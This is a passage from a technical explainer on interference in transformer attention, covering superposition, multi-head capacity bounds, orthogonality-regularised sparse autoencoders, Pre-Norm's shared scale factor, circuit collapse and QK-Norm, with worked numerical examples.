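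That would usually be good enough to compare two keys, but a head may have to choose among thousands. The largest of 1,000 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Here that is about 1.6, well above the matching key's average score of 1, so the matching key gets the highest score only about one time in ten.

In general, the standard deviation of an unrelated score is $\sqrt{ps/d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the head's width. For a width of 64 and a wanted match worth 1, the interference grows as follows:

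| Features active in the query and in each key | Standard deviation of an unrelated score | Average largest of 1,000 unrelated scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Doubling the number of active features on both sides doubles the error, and the head would have to be four times as wide to undo this. Text length matters less. With four active features, going from 1,000 to 100,000 unrelated keys raises the largest score from 1.6 to about 2.2.

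### What scaling cannot fix and training can

Scaling up the scores or lowering the softmax temperature does not change the order of the keys, so a wrong key that was ahead of the right one gains even more attention relative to it. If the wrong key scores 1.6 and the right key scores 1, the wrong key gets 1.8 times as much attention. Multiplying both scores by ten raises that ratio to about 400. A higher temperature makes the two keys' attention weights more equal, but it also spreads attention over all the other keys.

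The head does better if it treats features unequally. If its query-key matrix keeps only the wanted direction $f$, the score is $(f \cdot q)(f \cdot k)$, where $q$ and $k$ are the query and key from before. The factor $f \cdot q$ is the same for every key, so it doesn't affect their order as long as it is positive. For an unrelated key, $f \cdot k$ is the sum of only four overlaps and has a standard deviation of 0.25. The largest of 1,000 such values averages 0.8, and the matching key now has the highest score about four times in five. However, the head can no longer test for any other feature.

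A head that has to test for many features can still gain from well-chosen directions, but only within limits. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, restate an inequality published by Welch in 1974, which gives a minimum for how much unit vectors must overlap when they outnumber the dimensions. A similar argument applies to the table of scores $M_{ij}$, whose rank is at most the head's width. If each of $n$ features must score 1 with itself, the mean squared score of all the other pairs is at least

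$$\frac{n/d_k - 1}{n - 1}$$

For 1,000 features and a width of 64, the square root of this lower bound is 0.121. Random directions give 0.125, so training can reduce the typical error over all pairs by only about 3%.

Training can change which pairs have the errors. Among 1,000 random directions in 64 dimensions, the worst of the roughly 500,000 pairs overlaps by about 0.55. A trained head can avoid overlaps this large or confine them to features that never occur in the same text. Every pair counts equally toward the minimum, but only active pairs affect a score. The random calculation is therefore a baseline, and a trained head's interference depends on the data as well as the weights.

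Superposition can add this interference without destroying the information. Miller and colleagues also restate a theorem from compressed sensing. If no two unit directions overlap by more than $\mu$ in absolute value, a vector made from fewer than $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$ of them has no other equally sparse decomposition. For $\mu = 0.125$, this covers any combination of up to four features. So a head can rank a key below the wrong one even when the key fully determines which four features are active, because finding the decomposition takes a nonlinear procedure and the head only computes a dot product.

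### How many relations a layer can store

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) studies how many matches a whole attention layer can handle, using a task called relational graph recognition. The task has $m$ items, each with a fixed vector of dimension $d_{\text{model}}$, and a list of $m'$ relations of the form "item A should attend to item B". The layer receives a subset of the items and must find which of each item's targets are present. Its query and key weights have to encode the full list of relations, because any subset may come up.

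Adler measures the layer's size by its total key width $D_K$, the number of heads times the width of each. A layer that can learn every possible list of $m'$ relations needs at least

$$D_K = \Omega\!\left(\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}} \log \frac{m^2}{m'}\right)$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". The basic argument counts possibilities. The query and key matrices contain $2\, d_{\text{model}} D_K$ numbers, and if each has limited precision, they can take only so many distinct values. There must be at least as many of these as there are possible lists. A second proof drops the limit on precision and assumes instead that weights and embeddings have bounded size and that right and wrong pairs differ in score by a fixed margin.

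The bound implies that each unit of total key width can hold at most on the order of $d_{\text{model}}$ relations, divided by a logarithmic factor. This limit applies to every training method, including those that also learn the embeddings.

The bound does not depend on how the layer divides its width into heads, but the division still matters. To show why, Adler constructs weights for the case where every item has exactly one target, so no item needs several heads to attend to different targets.

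1. Each item gets a random signature, a list of $d_k$ entries that are +1 or −1.
2. An item's key should be its own signature, and its query should be its target's signature. A correct pair then scores $d_k$, while a wrong pair typically scores around $\pm\sqrt{d_k}$.
3. When there are many more items than dimensions, the items' vectors overlap, so the construction's linear maps reproduce the signatures only approximately. Each query and key also contains traces of the signatures of other items that the head handles.
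4. If a head handles $B$ items, the main error from these traces is about $\frac{B}{d_{\text{model}}} \sqrt{d_k \log m}$. To keep it below the correct score, $d_k$ must grow with the square of $B/d_{\text{model}}$.

A single head that handles all $m$ items needs a width proportional to $(m/d_{\text{model}})^2 \log m$. If $m/d_{\text{model}}$ heads handle $d_{\text{model}}$ items each, their total width need only be proportional to $(m/d_{\text{model}}) \log m$. With eight times as many items as dimensions, the single head needs about eight times the combined width of the multiple heads, ignoring constants. Adler notes that this comparison applies to this construction and does not rule out a better design for a single head.

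The advantage also depends on how the layer combines its heads. In the main analysis, a pair's final score is the highest score any head gives it. If the layer added the raw scores instead, the heads would be equivalent to one wide head, and the advantage would disappear. Real layers apply softmax within each head, which also keeps the heads from acting as one wide head. Adler's construction for softmax needs an extra factor of $\log m$ in total width, and it is unclear whether that factor is necessary.

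### Tests of the capacity analysis

Adler trained simplified attention layers on 64 to 512 items with random, frozen vectors of 16 to 64 dimensions. Each context contained 16 items by default. For each setting, the experiments searched for the smallest total key width at which some number of heads reached an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. This threshold followed the predicted formula closely:

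$$D_K \approx 1.19\, \frac{m \log m}{d_{\text{model}}} \qquad (R^2 = 0.944)$$

The best number of heads rose roughly in proportion to $m/d_{\text{model}}$, and the heads at the threshold were narrow, with a median width of 11. With 256 items in 32 dimensions, a single head did not reach 0.99 at any width searched, but several small heads did.

A more realistic test used a full transformer block and frozen token embeddings from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The block had to memorise a successor for each of 6,144 tokens. Given 16 pairs of tokens and a query token, it then had to find the pair containing the query's successor and output the other token in that pair. Each pair occupied a single position as the sum of its two embeddings, so the block needed to attend to only one position. Layers with several heads approached perfect accuracy as the total key width rose to 512. With one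 head and a width of 256 or more, a substantial fraction of training runs collapsed to almost zero accuracy, and the others levelled off at about 81%.

The collapsed runs show that a single head was also harder to train, so interference may not explain the whole gap. More heads did not always help. Eight heads sharing a total width of 64 had only eight dimensions each, which was too few. In another test, with 64 items in 32 dimensions, a single head performed about as well as several. This fits the theory, which predicts that using several heads has little advantage when the items barely outnumber the dimensions.

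Adler also argues that the analysis fits the design of large models, such as GPT-3 with its 96 heads per layer. The analysis offers a plausible reason for having many heads, but the experiments covered only single layers on controlled tasks, and other explanations could fit the design.

### One relation spread over several heads

Adler's construction assigns each relation to one head. Trained models don't have to do this, because a layer adds its heads' outputs and later layers mostly receive the sum. *Superposition across heads* means that a layer spreads one attention relation over several heads, while each head takes part in several relations. It resembles the superposition of features, with heads in place of dimensions.

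Spreading a relation across several heads can average out interference. Suppose four heads copy the same kind of information, and each gives 40% of its attention to the right token and 60% to a wrong token that no other head attends to. Every head attends mostly to a wrong token, but summed over the four heads, the right token receives 1.6 units of attention and each wrong token only 0.6.

Heads can also cancel each other's errors. One head might split its attention equally between the right token and a similar-looking one, copying half of each token's value. If another head attends only to the similar-looking token and subtracts half of that token's value, the sum contains only the right token's information. Neither head's attention pattern shows the relation that the two implement together, so a researcher who tested each head separately could wrongly conclude that the layer confuses the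 two tokens.

The evidence that trained models do this is indirect. Pruning studies have found that models can lose many heads with little effect on performance. Adler suggests that copies of an important relation in several heads could reduce noise, but also reads the pruning finding as a sign of spare capacity, with only a fraction of the possible relations in heavy use. Pruning results alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and neither requires heads to cancel each other's errors.

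### Training features to overlap less

A different approach is to change the features themselves. Miller and colleagues do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns a large dictionary of feature directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Their dictionary has 65,536 directions for the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and uses 20 directions at a time. They add a penalty to the autoencoder's training objective:

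$$\lambda \sum_{i > j} (f_i \cdot f_j)^2$$

The penalty is zero only if all the directions are orthogonal, which is impossible for 65,536 non-zero directions in this space. To save computation, each training step applies it to a random sample of 1,024 directions. The researchers then insert the autoencoder after layer 12, so later layers receive only its output, and fine-tune the model on mathematics problems so that it works with the autoencoder.

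They also prove a bound on the error of an intervention. Let $Z$ be the list of feature amounts, and suppose an experimenter adds $\delta$ to feature $j$. Let $Y$ be the output the model would give if features did not interfere, and $\hat{Y}$ the output when it reads each feature using that feature's own direction. For unit-length features,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Y - \hat{Y}\|^2 \le C \Big( \mathbb{E}\,\|(G - I) Z\|^2 + \delta^2 \sum_{k \ne j} (f_k \cdot f_j)^2 \Big)$$

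where $G$ is the table of dot products between features, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $C$ depends on how strongly the output responds to the features. The first term covers interference that was already there, and the second covers what the intervention adds. Both vanish if the features are orthogonal.

The bound assumes that the model reads every feature with its own direction. A reader that compensates for overlaps, where one exists, could do better. Welch's inequality implies that the sum in the second term averages at least $65{,}536 / 2{,}304 - 1 \approx 27$ over a dictionary of this size with unit-length directions, and random directions would give about 28. A penalty can separate features that have clustered together, but it can't make this sum small while all the directions remain in the dictionary.

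To test interventions, Miller and colleagues found 12 features that stand for male first names. They put each name into 30 mathematics problems and replaced its feature with another name's during generation, which gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the model's answer about 70.9% of the time with the strongest penalty, compared with 60.1% without a penalty. The old name almost never appeared under any setting, and accuracy did not change significantly.

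Results for other concepts were mixed. At the same intervention strength, the right animal appeared in 93.4% of answers with the strongest penalty and 90.6% without one. The right location appeared less often with that penalty (56.4%) than without one (60.0%). In a smaller experiment with names in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the new name again appeared more often with stronger penalties. These tests measure what a fine-tuned model writes, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from attention scores.

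The paper gives no figures for reconstruction error, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost by rewriting the activations. The dictionary with the strongest penalty uses only about two thirds as many features as the one without a penalty. Miller and colleagues suggest that more orthogonal features cover the same space with less duplication, but they say the unused features could also be a training artefact. A larger problem is that, after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, the model with the autoencoder often wrote false statements, while the model without it did not. Miller and colleagues suspect that Wikipedia contains more concepts than the dictionary has room for.

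Orthogonality may also have benefits unrelated to interventions. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) enforces it because ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to merge independent features into one, or let a specialised feature replace a general one in some cases.

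## How normalising the whole vector couples its subspaces

Pre-Norm adds interference that a head cannot avoid by having the unwanted directions in its null space. Even if a head's matrices map part of the vector to zero, that part still adds to the vector's length, which determines how much normalisation rescales the rest.

### The shared scale factor

Take a token's vector $x = p + r$, where $p$ holds the token's position and $r$ holds everything else in a linearly independent subspace. Let $P$ be the projection that recovers the position part, so that $Px = p$ without normalisation. Menary and colleagues work out what the same projection gives once Pre-Norm has divided the vector by its length:

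$$P\left(\frac{x}{|x|}\right) = \frac{p}{|p + r|}$$

The numerator contains only position, but the denominator contains everything. Every part of the vector gets the same multiplier, $1/|x|$, which is the *shared scale factor*. With RMSNorm's constant $\sqrt{n}$ included and its gain folded into $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the score of candidate token $t$ is

$$w_t = \frac{n\; x^\top W_{QK}\, y_t}{|x|\,|y_t|}$$

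The product $x^\top W_{QK}\, y_t$ is the score without normalisation, so the earlier null-space conditions still determine what the numerator depends on.

The query token's length $|x|$ is the same for every candidate, so irrelevant information in the query token only sharpens or flattens the attention, as a change of temperature would. The key tokens' lengths $|y_t|$ differ between candidates, so irrelevant information in one key token can shrink its score while another score stays the same, which can change their order.

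This happens in the earlier two-token example, where $A = (1, 0, 0, 2)$ and $B = (0.8, 0.6, 1, 0)$. The first two coordinates hold position, the last two hold identity, and the query is for position $(1, 0)$. Without normalisation, $A$ scored 1 and $B$ scored 0.8. Dividing by the lengths $\sqrt5$ and $\sqrt2$, and leaving out the factors common to both tokens, gives

$$w_A = \frac{1}{2.236} = 0.447, \qquad w_B = \frac{0.8}{1.414} = 0.566$$

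$B$ now scores higher despite its worse position, because $A$ has the longer identity part. This happens even though $W_K$ still maps identity to zero. $A$ would still score higher if its identity part were shorter than about 1.46. If the head sharpens its attention by multiplying both scores by ten, $B$'s share rises from 53% to 77%.

Normalisation also undoes some of the cancellation that softmax provides. A component that all keys share would otherwise add the same amount $c$ to every score, which has no effect after softmax. Normalisation changes that amount to $c/|y_t|$, which varies with the length of the key's vector. Suppose two keys have vectors of length 1 and 0.9, and unnormalised scores of 1 and 0.5. After normalisation the scores are 1 and 0.56, so the first key still scores higher. If a shared component adds 10 to both unnormalised scores and the lengths stay the same, the normalised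 scores are 11 and 11.67, and the second key scores higher.

The query token's length $|x|$ can also change the order of the keys' scores if the model adds a bias to its queries after normalisation. The score then has two parts. The first compares the two tokens and shrinks as $|x|$ grows, and the second depends only on the key. For example, if one key gets 2 from the first part and 0 from the second, and another gets 1 and 0.8, the first key leads by 2 to 1.8. Doubling $|x|$ halves the first part, so the first key then trails by 1 to 1.3. GPT-2 has such biases, but many newer models don't.

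### Orthogonal spheres

Theorem 2 of Menary and colleagues states that to keep subspaces separable under Pre-Norm, a model must represent them as *orthogonal spheres*, meaning that each part of the vector has a constant length and any two parts are at right angles. The argument for two heads that read parts $A$ and $B$ is as follows.

1. The numerator of the score is the same as without normalisation, so $A$ and $B$ must be linearly independent, as in Theorem 1.
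2. The score of the head that reads $A$ also contains $|x|$, so $|x|$ must not change when the content of $B$ changes. The other head requires the same for changes in $A$. The total length must therefore be constant.
3. If the vector has no further parts, $|x|^2 = |x_A|^2 + |x_B|^2 + 2\,x_A \cdot x_B$. Each term depends on different information, so each must be constant by itself.
4. Suppose the dot product were a constant other than zero. Some coordinate of $x_B$ would then follow from $x_A$ and the other coordinates of $x_B$, so the two parts would not be independent. The dot product must therefore be zero.

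The last step is wrong in general. Let $x_A = (1, \pm1, 0, 0)$ and $x_B = (0.5, 0, \pm1, 1)$, with the two signs chosen independently. The sum is $(1.5, \pm1, \pm1, 1)$, whose squared length is 5.25 for all four combinations. The dot product of the parts is always 0.5, so they are not orthogonal, yet one head can read the first sign and another the second without interference. Step 4 does not account for coordinates that can be known simply because they never vary. The 0.5 in $x_B$ is the same for every token, so predicting it from $x_A$ gives no information about the sign in $x_B$.

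Step 3 has a similar gap. Let $x_A$ be $(0.5, 0, 0)$ or $(-1.5, 0, 0)$, and let $x_B = (0.5, 0.5, \pm1)$. The total is $(\pm1, 0.5, \pm1)$, which always has length 1.5, even though the second value of $x_A$ is three times as long as the first.

The condition properly concerns the parts that vary. Let $c$ be the whole vector for some combination of contents, $u$ a change in $A$, and $v$ a change in $B$. If every combination can occur, then $c$, $c+u$, $c+v$ and $c+u+v$ must all have the same length, and

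$$|c+u+v|^2 - |c+u|^2 - |c+v|^2 + |c|^2 = 2\,u \cdot v = 0$$

So every change in $A$ must be orthogonal to every change in $B$, and each change must leave the total length unchanged. Constant offsets are unrestricted. The theorem's condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

The corrected condition is still strict. A line crosses a sphere at no more than two points, so a feature stored along a single direction can take only two values. The features in the toy models of superposition, which are usually zero and otherwise take a range of values, don't satisfy the condition unless the model stores a second coordinate that compensates. The pair $(\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$ from the induction circuit satisfies it because the pair always has length 1. Each sphere also has one fewer degree of freedom than the subspace it lies in. In an example from Menary and colleagues, a five-dimensional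 stream has room for an ordinary sphere and a circle, but not for two ordinary spheres.

Some heads also work without exactly independent scores. If a head only has to rank its keys correctly, normalisation does no harm as long as the candidates for each query have equal vector lengths, even if that length varies from text to text.

Menary and colleagues expect training to approach the spherical structure without reaching it exactly. Gradient descent moves in finite steps, other uses of the stream may conflict with the structure, and a trained model may receive combinations of features that were absent from its training data. It may help that the values heads copy also come from normalised vectors, so a head's messages already lie on a stretched sphere, which is close to the shape that later layers need. *Three-Phase Transformer*, a 2026 paper on normalising groups of channels separately,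 calls the theorem the strongest theoretical motivation for doing so. The theorem gives a reason for that design but doesn't show that current models suffer from the problem.

### When attention switches to another token

Menary and colleagues model the interference from imperfect structure as random noise on the lengths of queries, keys and values. They look mainly at *sparse attention*, where a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, as in the induction circuit.

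By their Theorem 5, sparse attention is stable under very small noise in the queries and keys. Let $m_t = W_O v_t$ be the message that token $t$ would contribute, and $\bar m$ the average message weighted by attention. Small errors $\epsilon_t$ in the keys change the head's output by approximately

$$\sum_t a_t\,(m_t - \bar m)\;(q \cdot \epsilon_t)$$

If one token has all the attention, its message is the average, so its term is zero. The other tokens' terms are also zero because their weights are zero. However, an error in the selected token's value passes directly into the output.

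The approximation fails when noise is large enough to change which key scores highest. Attention then moves to a different token, and the head copies the wrong information. Menary and colleagues call this *circuit collapse*. In the induction circuit, it would happen if the previous-token head attended to some other token, because the induction head would then match against the wrong record.

Theorem 7 gives the threshold. Suppose noise multiplies the key of token $t$ by $1 + \kappa_t$, and let $t^*$ be the token that should win. When the scores are positive, another token overtakes it if

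$$\frac{w_{t^*}}{w_t} < \frac{1 + \kappa_t}{1 + \kappa_{t^*}}$$

In the exact scores, the query's factor multiplies both sides and cancels. The published version drops a small product term, so it still contains the query's noise, which appears to matter when the keys are also noisy.

In the two-token example, the ratio of the unnormalised scores is 1.25 and the ratio of the lengths is $\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.58$. The ratio of the lengths is larger, so normalising reverses the order of the scores.

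The condition doesn't depend on temperature, so sharper attention doesn't keep a head from switching keys. The attention weight also doesn't show how close the head is to switching. With two keys, a weight of 95% on the first means its score is about 2.9 higher. If the scores are 10 and 7.1, the second key needs a relative advantage of about 42% to overtake the first, but if they are 100 and 97.1, it needs only 3%.

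Differences in direction between its keys protect a head from switching to the wrong one. If the keys start equally long and the right one points the same way as the query, a key 10 degrees away has to become about 1.5% longer than the right key to overtake it, and a key 30 degrees away about 15% longer. For the previous-token head with a single frequency $\omega$, the keys next to the right one have $\cos\omega$ times its score, so a switch takes a length advantage of about 0.5% at 0.1 radians per token and 85% at 1 radian per token.

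A positive scale factor can't change a score's sign, so a head that gives the right key a positive score and all other keys negative scores can't collapse this way. If all scores are negative, the effect reverses, because a long irrelevant part moves a key's score up towards zero and gives that key more attention.

### Experiments on an addition task

Menary and colleagues trained small transformers to do sums such as 453+16+17−(−846). The baseline model has 10 layers with 12 heads of width 64 and a 512-dimensional residual stream. It reads and writes one character at a time, and its sums contain three, four or six numbers of two or three digits. On new sums of this kind, it predicted 91.4% of the answer characters correctly, and most of its errors were in the later digits.

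They first measured how much token lengths vary. For each head, they compared every token's length with the median and weighted it by the attention the token received, so that tokens the head ignores hardly count. They left out the start-of-sequence token, whose length often differs from the rest. In the baseline, 90% of this distribution was within ±20% of the median. Across all three models they trained with Pre-Norm, 90% was within roughly ±30%.

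The lengths varied more in comparison models that use QKV-Norm, which normalises queries, keys and values after the head computes them, although the difference was smaller in one variant. This fits the theory that Pre-Norm favours similar lengths. However, the position part had a constant length at initialisation by design, so not all of the structure came from training. The measured spread is also only an upper limit on interference, because some of it may come from the information the head is supposed to read.

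They then added random errors of 1% (root mean square) to the lengths of queries, keys and messages in every layer at once. Accuracy fell by at least about 10%, and by at least about 20% in a variant with eight layers. Errors of around 1% had little effect when they were added only to the queries and keys of sparse heads. Most of the damage came from heads that spread their attention over several tokens.

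This pattern agrees with Theorem 5, but Menary and colleagues point out other explanations. Spread-out attention may be more common or more important in the model, and noise in early layers disturbs the inputs of later ones. The model's token lengths also naturally vary by 20%, yet it can't tolerate random errors of 1%. This is probably because natural lengths are a fixed function of the content, so training can adapt to them, whereas the added noise is new on every run. If so, the drop in accuracy may mainly reflect how precisely the model does arithmetic.

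The test of circuit collapse disturbs each layer separately to avoid the build-up across layers. It counts the attention patterns that gave one token at least 95% of the attention before the disturbance and gave the most attention to a different token after it.

| Model | Layers, heads per layer, stream dimension | Noise at which 1% of sparse patterns switch |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10, 12, 512 | 11% |
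| Alternate | 8, 12, 512 | 7.5% |
| Large (harder sums) | 12, 16, 1,024 | 5.5% |

If the new pattern must also give one token at least 95% of the attention, the baseline figure rises to 17%. The noise was uniform, so a level of 11% means errors of up to about ±19%. At most, these errors multiply the ratio of two keys' scores by 1.47, so a key could overtake the highest-scoring one only if its original score was at least 68% as large.

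Menary and colleagues say that they did not observe natural interference, or even confirm that their models use independent subspaces. All the disturbances were artificial. The noise was also independent across heads, whereas under Pre-Norm every head in a layer is given the same scale factor for a given token, so real errors would be correlated. Several heads can partly average out independent errors, but not an error they all share.

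### Why the total length may vary little

A total made up of many independent parts varies less, in relative terms, than the parts do. Suppose a token's vector consists of 100 orthogonal components of similar size, and the squared length of each varies independently with a standard deviation of 50%. The squared total length then varies by $50\%/\sqrt{100} = 5\%$. Taking the square root halves small relative changes, so the length itself varies by only about 2.5%. For $m$ such components with variation $s$, the general formula is

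$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of } |x|}{\text{mean of } |x|} \approx \frac{s}{2\sqrt{m}}$$

If the lengths are independent and roughly normally distributed with a spread of 2.5%, a key with 90% of the top key's score would overtake it in only about 1 in 700 cases. This is probably the best reason to think that Pre-Norm does little harm in large models, which store many things about each token at once.

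The argument needs the components to be independent and none of them to dominate:

| Make-up of the vector (each squared length varies by 50%) | Variation of the total length |
|---|---|
| 100 equal, independent components | 2.5% |
| 25 equal, independent components | 5% |
| 4 equal, independent components | 12.5% |
| 100 components, one of which supplies half the squared length | about 13% |
| 100 components that grow and shrink together | about 25% |

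Superposition weakens the argument somewhat. If a token has 20 active features on average, all equally strong and each switching on rarely and independently, the number of active features varies by about 22% and the vector's length by about 11%. Overlaps between features also make the length vary, by about 2.6% for random directions in 768 dimensions, almost regardless of how many features are active.

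Lengths in the addition models vary more than in the optimistic case. If they are roughly normally distributed, a range of ±20% covering 90% of tokens means a standard deviation of about 12%, close to the figure for four equal components. At that spread, the key with 90% of the top key's score would outscore it about one time in four. But these models are small and have a 17-character vocabulary, so language models may average over many more components.

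### Lengths in language models

For ordinary tokens in GPT-2, the available evidence supports the averaging argument. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, cites earlier observations that the standard deviation of the residual vector, which determines the scale factor, "does not vary a lot between different forward passes". The exceptions are the first token of a text and the markers that separate texts. But GPT-2 small still relies on the variation that exists, since it stopped working when Heimersheim replaced every token's scale with an average in all layers at once. The step that feeds the values seemed more sensitive to this change than the one that feeds queries and keys, so the failure is weak evidence about attention scores in particular.

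Vector lengths also grow with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that they grow by a factor of 4.3 across the layers it analysed in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. Growth shared by all tokens doesn't change how a head ranks the keys within a layer, but information written once in an early layer makes up a shrinking share of the vector. A later head therefore needs larger weights to read that information equally strongly.

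The first token is a large exception. In GPT-2 Medium, its vector is close to ten times as long as those of other tokens, according to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). If a head reads a component that is equally large in the first token and another token before normalisation, that component will be about a tenth as large in the first token as in the other afterwards.

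Many newer models show the same effect in a more extreme form. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied *massive activations* in Llama and Qwen models. These are values in a few coordinates of a few tokens that exceed typical values by orders of magnitude. One or two early blocks create them and one or a few late blocks cancel them, where a block is a single attention or feed-forward step. In Llama 2 7B, they appear at block 4 of 64 and disappear at block 62. *House of Cards* (2024) locates them at the first position or at delimiters, depending on the model.

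When one coordinate of a vector grows very large, normalisation shrinks all the others. Take a vector with 4,096 coordinates of size 1, which has length 64. If one coordinate rises to 1,000, the length becomes about 1,002, and the others are about 16 times smaller after normalisation than they would have been. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) argues instead that one coordinate can grow very large with little effect, because with Pre-Norm the next block's computation depends far more on a vector's direction than on its length. Growth does have little effect when all the coordinates grow in proportion, but growth in a single coordinate also changes the direction.

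Sun and colleagues find that normalisation turns the affected tokens into sparse, nearly constant vectors, whatever else they contained. Heads can use these vectors as *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Here one subspace nearly erases the others, and the model appears to use this effect. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single channel in the input to the responsible feed-forward layer determines whether the massive activation appears.

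For most heads, though, this need not make the wrong token win by accident. *House of Cards* notes that queries tend to have a positive cosine similarity with the keys of these tokens and a negative one with all other keys. When the signs differ in this way, a positive scale factor cannot change which token scores higher.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, come closest to calculating the coupling in a trained language model. They analysed the first layer of GPT-2 small, where each token's vector is just a token embedding $e$ plus a position embedding $p$. The part of the score that compares two positions is

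$$\frac{p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j}{\sigma(e_i + p_i)\;\sigma(e_j + p_j)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a vector's coordinates. (LayerNorm's other linear steps are folded into $W_{QK}$.) The numerator contains no information about the words, but the denominator does.

GPT-2's embeddings have some of the structure that separability requires. The variance of the position embeddings is constant for nearly all positions, and their covariance with the token embeddings is on average 46 times smaller than the token embeddings' own variance. But the variance of the token embeddings tends to be larger for rarer tokens, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between frequency and variance. Normalisation therefore shrinks the position part of a rare word's key more than that of a common word's, so word frequency affects a comparison of positions.

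Kamoda and colleagues plotted this position term for a query at position 500, using the smallest, mean and largest scales that items in the vocabulary would give the key token. They found that, overall, the position terms favour nearby tokens regardless of which words are present. That suggests the leak changes how strong the preference is but does not remove it, though they did not measure how often the leak changes which token gets the most attention.

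A key's own scale can, however, change the ranking. The first token's position embedding has an exceptionally large variance, and in some heads its score before normalisation is negative. Because of the large variance, normalisation divides this score by a large number, which brings it closer to zero and above the scores of other tokens, making the first token an attention sink. In longer texts, nearby tokens can outscore it again. The large scale comes from the position embedding itself, so this doesn't show word identity disturbing a head that reads position.

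*Readout is not Recovery* (2026) tested whether the final RMSNorm's shared denominator caused a mismatch between two rankings of hidden dimensions in vision-language models. Moving the calculation from after the normalisation to before it changed the overlap between the rankings by at most 0.008. The test compared rankings without changing any activations, and the final normalisation feeds the model's output, not an attention layer.

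No published study appears to have tested this interference directly in a language model. Such a test would hold fixed the part of a key token's vector that a head reads, replace the rest with the corresponding part of other real tokens' vectors, and measure how much attention changes through the scale factor alone. The length measurements suggest that the changes would usually be small for ordinary tokens in GPT-2, but they can't show how often two keys' scores are close enough for a small change to matter.

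## Normalising queries and keys instead, or removing normalisation

Pre-Norm lets irrelevant information affect attention scores because it divides by the length of the whole residual vector before any head has picked out the part it reads. Two possible remedies both have drawbacks. One is to normalise the queries and keys instead, after the head has computed them. The other is to remove the token-specific division from a trained model and fine-tune the model to work without it.

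### Normalising after the projection

Under *QKV-Norm*, a head first computes its queries, keys and values and then normalises each of them, so the score becomes

$$w_t = \mathrm{Norm}(W_Q\, x)^\top\, \mathrm{Norm}(W_K\, y_t)$$

*QK-Norm* normalises the queries and keys but not the values. Theorem 3 of Menary and colleagues states that under QKV-Norm, separable subspaces only have to be linearly independent. This is the same condition as without any normalisation, and much weaker than the orthogonal spheres required by Theorem 2. If $W_K$ maps everything outside one subspace to zero, the key and its length depend only on that subspace, so dividing by the length can't bring back anything the projection removed.

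In the two-token example, $A = (1, 0, 0, 2)$ and $B = (0.8, 0.6, 1, 0)$, and $W_K$ keeps the first two coordinates, which hold position. The keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ already have length 1, so normalising them changes nothing apart from a constant factor. A query for position $(1, 0)$ again gives scores of 1 and 0.8, so $A$ scores higher than $B$ however long the identity parts are.

This works because the position parts are equally long. If the head reads only the first coordinate, its keys are the numbers 1 and 0.8, and normalisation turns both into 1. The head can then no longer distinguish the tokens, because normalisation keeps only the sign of a one-dimensional key.

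Menary and colleagues count this loss for the general case. If an $N$-dimensional stream has $N_s$ separable subspaces, heads can use $N$ continuous degrees of freedom without normalisation, but only $N - N_s$ under either QKV-Norm or Pre-Norm with RMSNorm. Pre-Norm removes one degree of freedom per subspace because the model has to keep the part of the stream in each subspace at a constant length. With QKV-Norm, these parts can have any length, but the head discards the length when it reads them.

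A head can recover the length by using another key dimension for a constant. Say every token's vector has a component of size 1 in some direction, and the key includes it alongside the first coordinate. The keys are then $(1, 1)$ and $(0.8, 1)$. After normalisation, a query that tests the first coordinate gives 0.71 and 0.62. The order is right again, though the gap is smaller than before.

QK-Norm causes a related problem with tokens that lack the feature a head looks for. Without QK-Norm, such a token gets a small score because its key is short and contains only leftover interference. QK-Norm stretches this key to full length. In a head of width 64 whose leftover keys point in random directions and are a tenth as long as a matching key, this raises the largest of 1,000 unrelated scores from about 0.04 to 0.4 on average, which is still safely below a match's score of 1. But if the keys vary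 in only four dimensions, one of 1,000 random directions will point almost exactly along the query and score nearly as high as a real match.

### Models that use both Pre-Norm and QK-Norm

QK-Norm became popular because it stabilises training, not because of its effect on subspaces. It limits the growth of queries and keys, which can otherwise become so large that the scores saturate the softmax. In latent-attention models with 400 million parameters, Han and colleagues compared QK-Norm with clipping, which shrinks the query and key weights whenever the largest score exceeds a threshold. QK-Norm raised average accuracy on eight tasks from 44.75% to 46.33%. At a learning rate deliberately set too high, the model with clipping diverged after 884 steps, while the one with QK-Norm kept improving.

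A model can apply QK-Norm on top of Pre-Norm. With RMSNorm in both places, the shared scale factor then drops out of the attention scores:

1. Pre-Norm multiplies the token's vector $y_t$ by $s_t = \sqrt{n}/|y_t|$. (Its gain folds into $W_K$.)
2. Because $W_K$ is linear, the key is $W_K(s_t\, y_t) = s_t\, W_K\, y_t$.
3. QK-Norm divides the key by its own length, which contains the same factor:

$$\frac{s_t\, W_K\, y_t}{|s_t\, W_K\, y_t|} = \frac{W_K\, y_t}{|W_K\, y_t|}$$

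The query's factor cancels in the same way. Leaving out QK-Norm's learned gains and constant factors, the score is

$$w_t = \frac{x^\top W_{QK}\, y_t}{|W_Q\, x|\;|W_K\, y_t|}$$

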